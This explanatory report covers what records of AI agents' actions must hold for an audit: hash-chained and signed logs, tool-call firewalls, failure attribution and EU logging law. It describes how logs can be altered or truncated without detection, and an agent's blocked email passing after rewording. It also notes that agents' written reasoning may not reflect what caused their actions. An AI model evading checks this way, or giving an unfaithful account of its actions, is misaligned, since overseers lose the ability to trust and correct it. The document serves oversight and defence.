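A developer must also decide what happens when the stop system breaks. OpenAI designed Control Room to halt the models' output if the system goes down. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested let a call through if the gate crashed. OpenAI's choice is safer, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt research on all the models it controls. An airline might accept such an interruption for refunds, which can wait an hour, but not for rebooking passengers during a storm.

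## What a record must contain for an audit

Stopping an agent limits the damage, but someone still has to find out what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that it revealed data the company should have kept private. An auditor then has five questions. For each one, the paper defines a corresponding property of the record, which it calls a dimension of auditability.

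| Auditor's question | Dimension | What the record needs in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | action recoverability | the address and full text, not just "email sent" |
| In what context? | lifecycle coverage | earlier attempts, blocks, retries and approvals |
| Did it break a rule? | policy checkability | every fact that the rule depends on |
| Who was responsible? | responsibility attribution | the chain from the employee through the agent and its tools to any approver |
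| Can the auditor trust the record? | evidence integrity | protection against later changes |

A record can fail on any one of these requirements while meeting the rest. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and a person approved a reworded version. A log with only the final email would show a single action and no block, so the auditor could not ask whether the rewording was a way around the check.

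### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company requires a second employee, not the one who set the task, to approve any email that sends customer data outside. The agent's trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | task received | set by employee 27, full wording |
| 14:02:14 | database query | customer record 412, all returned fields |
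| 14:02:31 | email drafted | full text, model version |
| 14:02:32 | gate holds email | rule number, reason |
| 14:05:50 | email approved | decision, text shown to the approver |
| 14:05:51 | email sent | address, full text, mail server's receipt |

The trace doesn't record who approved the email. The agent's email broke the rule if employee 27 approved it, and complied if a colleague did. Adding every token and logit to the trace wouldn't help the auditor determine which happened. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, a third verdict besides "comply" and "violate". They prove that a rule is undecidable whenever a field it requires is missing from every entry that could settle it. If the log's format has no field for the approver, the rule is undecidable for every email the agent has sent.

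General measures of completeness can be high even when a record lacks a field the audit needs. All six events are in the trace, so its action coverage is 100%. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive. If each event needs four fields and only one event's approver is missing, fidelity is 5.75 / 6, or about 96%. A developer should therefore list the fields needed to check each rule. The gate is a convenient place to collect these fields, since it can read the approver's login at the moment of approval.

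A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the trace contained no approval event, it could be that nobody approved the email or that the software failed to log the approval. Markers for the start and end of each phase could separate the two cases, but Nian and colleagues leave that as an open problem. Their method also covers only rules that code can check. Deciding whether an email contains "information that could identify the customer" takes judgement, even when the record is complete.

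### What hash chains and signatures protect

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

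hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry in a fixed format, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. SHA-256 is a standard hash function. For an example with three entries, a toy function can replace it. The toy function multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits, with h₀ = 7.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if the approver becomes 31 |
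|---|---|---|
| agent read record 412 | 3 × 7 + 412 = 433, so 33 | 33 |
| employee 27 approved | 3 × 33 + 27 = 126, so 26 | 3 × 33 + 31 = 130, so 30 |
| agent emailed contact 905 | 3 × 26 + 905 = 983, so 83 | 3 × 30 + 905 = 995, so 95 |

If someone changes the approver in the stored log from 27 to 31, a verifier recomputes 30 and 95, which don't match the stored 26 and 83. (Changing 27 to 127 would fool the toy version, because it gives 26 again. With SHA-256, finding such a match is infeasible in practice.)

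The forger could also overwrite the stored hashes with 30 and 95. To prevent this, the logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key cannot sign the new hashes. But a company that runs its own log holds the private key, so it could rewrite and re-sign everything. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service for agents, notes that if a privileged user rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere.

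Deleting the third entry is even easier, and the first two keep their valid hashes and signatures. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a signed chain exposed altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for such evidence, adds a separately signed statement of the chain's length and latest hash. Without a similar statement, a log can reach the top of Nian and colleagues' scale and still lack the entries about the incident.

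Entries can also disappear by accident. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and saves each decision to a database before answering. Over 70 runs with deliberate faults, such as crashes and full disks, the service handled 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client had exactly one record. In a control set-up, the database confirmed each write before it was safely on disk. There, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every shortened chain of records still passed verification.

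Saving first has the opposite drawback, since the log can contain decisions that nobody acted on. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests got no answer but left a record, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An "allow" entry therefore proves only that the service permitted the email. The auditor needs the mail server's receipt to confirm that the agent sent it.

No chain or signature can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the agent took no action by a route the log doesn't cover.

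### The Aegis trial, a code scan and authorship without logs

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies of tools from their own research group. The first is a trial of Aegis, which *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes as a firewall for tool calls. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and applies the developer's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision in a signed hash chain.

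Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected. It wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice, because a call to a language model usually takes a second or more.

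The delay is the most useful of these results for auditing because it shows that a gate can check and record calls without slowing an agent much. Blocking 48 attacks is little evidence of the log's quality. The attacks also came from known categories, and even if they had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%. Yuan and colleagues did not test the audit trail by tampering with it or asking an auditor to reconstruct an incident. Aegis also records the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation, so its log may not show who was responsible when one agent hands a task to another.

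The second study scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 possible security weaknesses, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat this as a proxy for auditability, because a system with insecure tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The link is loose, since a project could have insecure tools and excellent logs, or secure tools and no logs. The count may also be inflated, because when the group ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automated triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Checking which projects record approvers, retries and tool results would measure auditability more directly.

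The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examines what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Its method gives each agent in a group a secret key, which slightly shifts the logits as the agent writes. An auditor who holds the keys can test each stretch of text for each agent's pattern. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

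Knowing which agent wrote a passage only partly establishes responsibility. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and used names recovered from the hidden signal to look for the agent at fault, they found it in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the signal. The method needs the cooperation of every agent and control of the decoder, so it rarely suits closed models. Heavy rewording also gradually erases the signal. In the email case, the method might show which agent wrote the paragraph with the customer's data, but not who approved the email or whether the agent sent it.

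None of the three studies carries an audit through from an incident to a verdict, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether a trace shows what went wrong

Even with a complete trace, it can be hard to tell which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, in which a model reads the log of a failed multi-agent run and has to name the agent and step responsible. The best models of the time named the right step in fewer than 10% of cases, according to *DoVer* (2025). Better prompting alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%.

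Newer models do much better but are still often wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short traces, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which average 29. The scores for long traces are all multiples of 1/28, so a single trace changes a model's score by almost four points. The models were better at finding the responsible agent, with 57% to 82% accuracy across both sets. A specialised method, *SIRCA* (2026), found the right step in 44% of short traces, or 57% if an answer one step away also counts.

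Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 220 failures with full inputs, tool results and system settings, then removed parts of the records to see what difference that made.

| What the trace contains | Right component found | Right step found |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 66% | 30% |
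| no metadata (agents' settings and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| neither | 54% | 17% |

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute scores. Those differences are good evidence for storing the assembled input at every step. Letting the software rerun parts of the failed task raised step accuracy only a little further, to 33%.

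All these scores compare a model's answer with a human label, and people often disagree about the cause. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people each marked the critical step in 110 failed coding runs, and in 24 runs no two chose the same step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as real ambiguity instead of noise. The misdirected email could have several causes. The query returned more fields than the task needed, the draft included them, and the approver let the draft through.

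*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment rather than opinion to find where failed coding runs went wrong. The experiment restarted the runs from many steps, repeated each restart several times, and measured how often the agent went on to succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 55% after reading a file, 10% after settling on a wrong diagnosis, and never after a test fails. The diagnosis accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points lost. The failing test accounts for only 10, even though it is the first visible sign of trouble.

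Four frontier models read 47 of these failed runs, and seven of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success had not fallen at about two-thirds of the steps they blamed. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A software engineer who labelled some of the same runs was less prone to report mistakes in successful ones, but the chance of success had not fallen at five of the ten steps tested from the engineer's labels. Restarts are an alternative, but they averaged 331 per failed run and require software that can rebuild the state of the task at each step.

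How a trace is displayed also affects how well people understand it. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about ten coding traces. Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly with ordinary logs and 95% with a diagram of the run, and took less than half as long with the diagram. The 95% probably overstates how well an auditor would do, because an auditor doesn't get a list of possible answers. *AgentStepper* (2026) reports a smaller study with open questions, in which participants identified the bug in 2 of 12 attempts with ordinary tools and in 6 of 10 with an interactive debugger.

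In many audits, the cause of the failure is secondary. An auditor can establish that nobody entitled to approve the email did so, even without knowing why the model drafted it badly. Code can check for authorised approval in every trace that records the necessary fields, whereas finding the cause still depends on unreliable judgement or resource-intensive experiments. The company needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat, but it should not base a finding of responsibility on a model's guess about which step was decisive.

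### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An auditor with an intact log can prove that the model generated this text, but not that the text describes what caused the action. The same limit applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked", which was also generated text. In answer engineering, some sentences of the reasoning come from hand-written rules.

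Zheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model's written answers can leave out information it has computed. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models as the models read failed traces. For Qwen 7B on short traces, a classifier picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model's written answers were right at most 14% of the time. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, which may account for part of the gap. The traces recorded other agents' failures, so the experiment does not measure how faithfully a model explains its own actions.

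Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of the agents' own summaries and preferred a record of observable actions.

The agent's reasoning text is still worth keeping because it can show an auditor where to look. If the agent wrote "the customer asked me to use this address", the auditor can search the customer's messages for it. If the address appears only in a web page the agent read, the stored page is the evidence of where it came from, and the agent's sentence is wrong. A line such as "this needs approval, but I'll send it anyway" would justify a close look at the approval log, but its absence would prove nothing. An auditor should therefore not clear or blame an agent on its reasoning alone.

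### What European law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification. The rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not an airline's cancellation assistant.

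The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must build in the logging. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under Article 21, the provider must give competent authorities access to the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request. These articles do not give customers a right to see the logs.

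None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. According to the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for standards and support measures to be in place first.

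Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs but leaves most of their contents open, and it does not mention hash chains or signatures. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The email trace is missing one of these fields, but Article 12 requires them only for remote biometric identification.

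Technical standards for agents' logs are still at an early stage. Shaw cites drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that would require a system to save a record before it answers. These drafts are not binding and may change. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer answers one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A customer could already ask a supplier to fill one in.

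### Privacy, retention and cost

A complete log of the misdirected email contains a second copy of the data that should not have left the company. European data protection law requires organisations to limit what personal data they collect and how long they keep it, which conflicts with the auditor's wish for full inputs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this but do not resolve it.

*aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. It encrypts the content of each entry and computes the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and keeps the fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor can then confirm that the agent sent an email and that someone approved it, but can no longer read the email or check any rule about its content. Fingerprints can also reveal short, guessable data such as email addresses, because anyone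 can hash a list of known addresses and look for a match, unless the software adds a secret value to the data before hashing it.

How long to keep the content depends on how late a complaint might arrive. Six months is enough if the recipient reports the email the next day, but not if a rejected applicant sues after eight months. A company could keep the approver, the rule and the verdict for years, and the full text for a shorter period.

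A record that stores the full input of every model call grows quickly, because each call repeats the conversation so far. If every step of a 20-step run adds 1,000 tokens, the stored inputs total 210,000 tokens, although only 20,000 are new. Storing each new piece once, with a list of the pieces that went into each call, preserves the same information in much less space.

The cryptography takes very little time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds. Waiting for the database to save each entry safely is slower, and in Shaw's system it took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Each entry also has to wait for the previous one, which limits how many decisions a customer organisation can make. On a laptop, one organisation could make a median of 58.5 per second before delays became excessive. That is about five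 million a day, more than most companies' agents would need, though a sudden burst could exceed the per-second limit.

When the service cannot save a record, the developer has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it continue. Shaw's system supports both. If the agent continues, the client leaves a marker showing that a call ran without a decision. The system lets the call run by default, so a company that wants to prevent unrecorded payments or emails has to change that setting.
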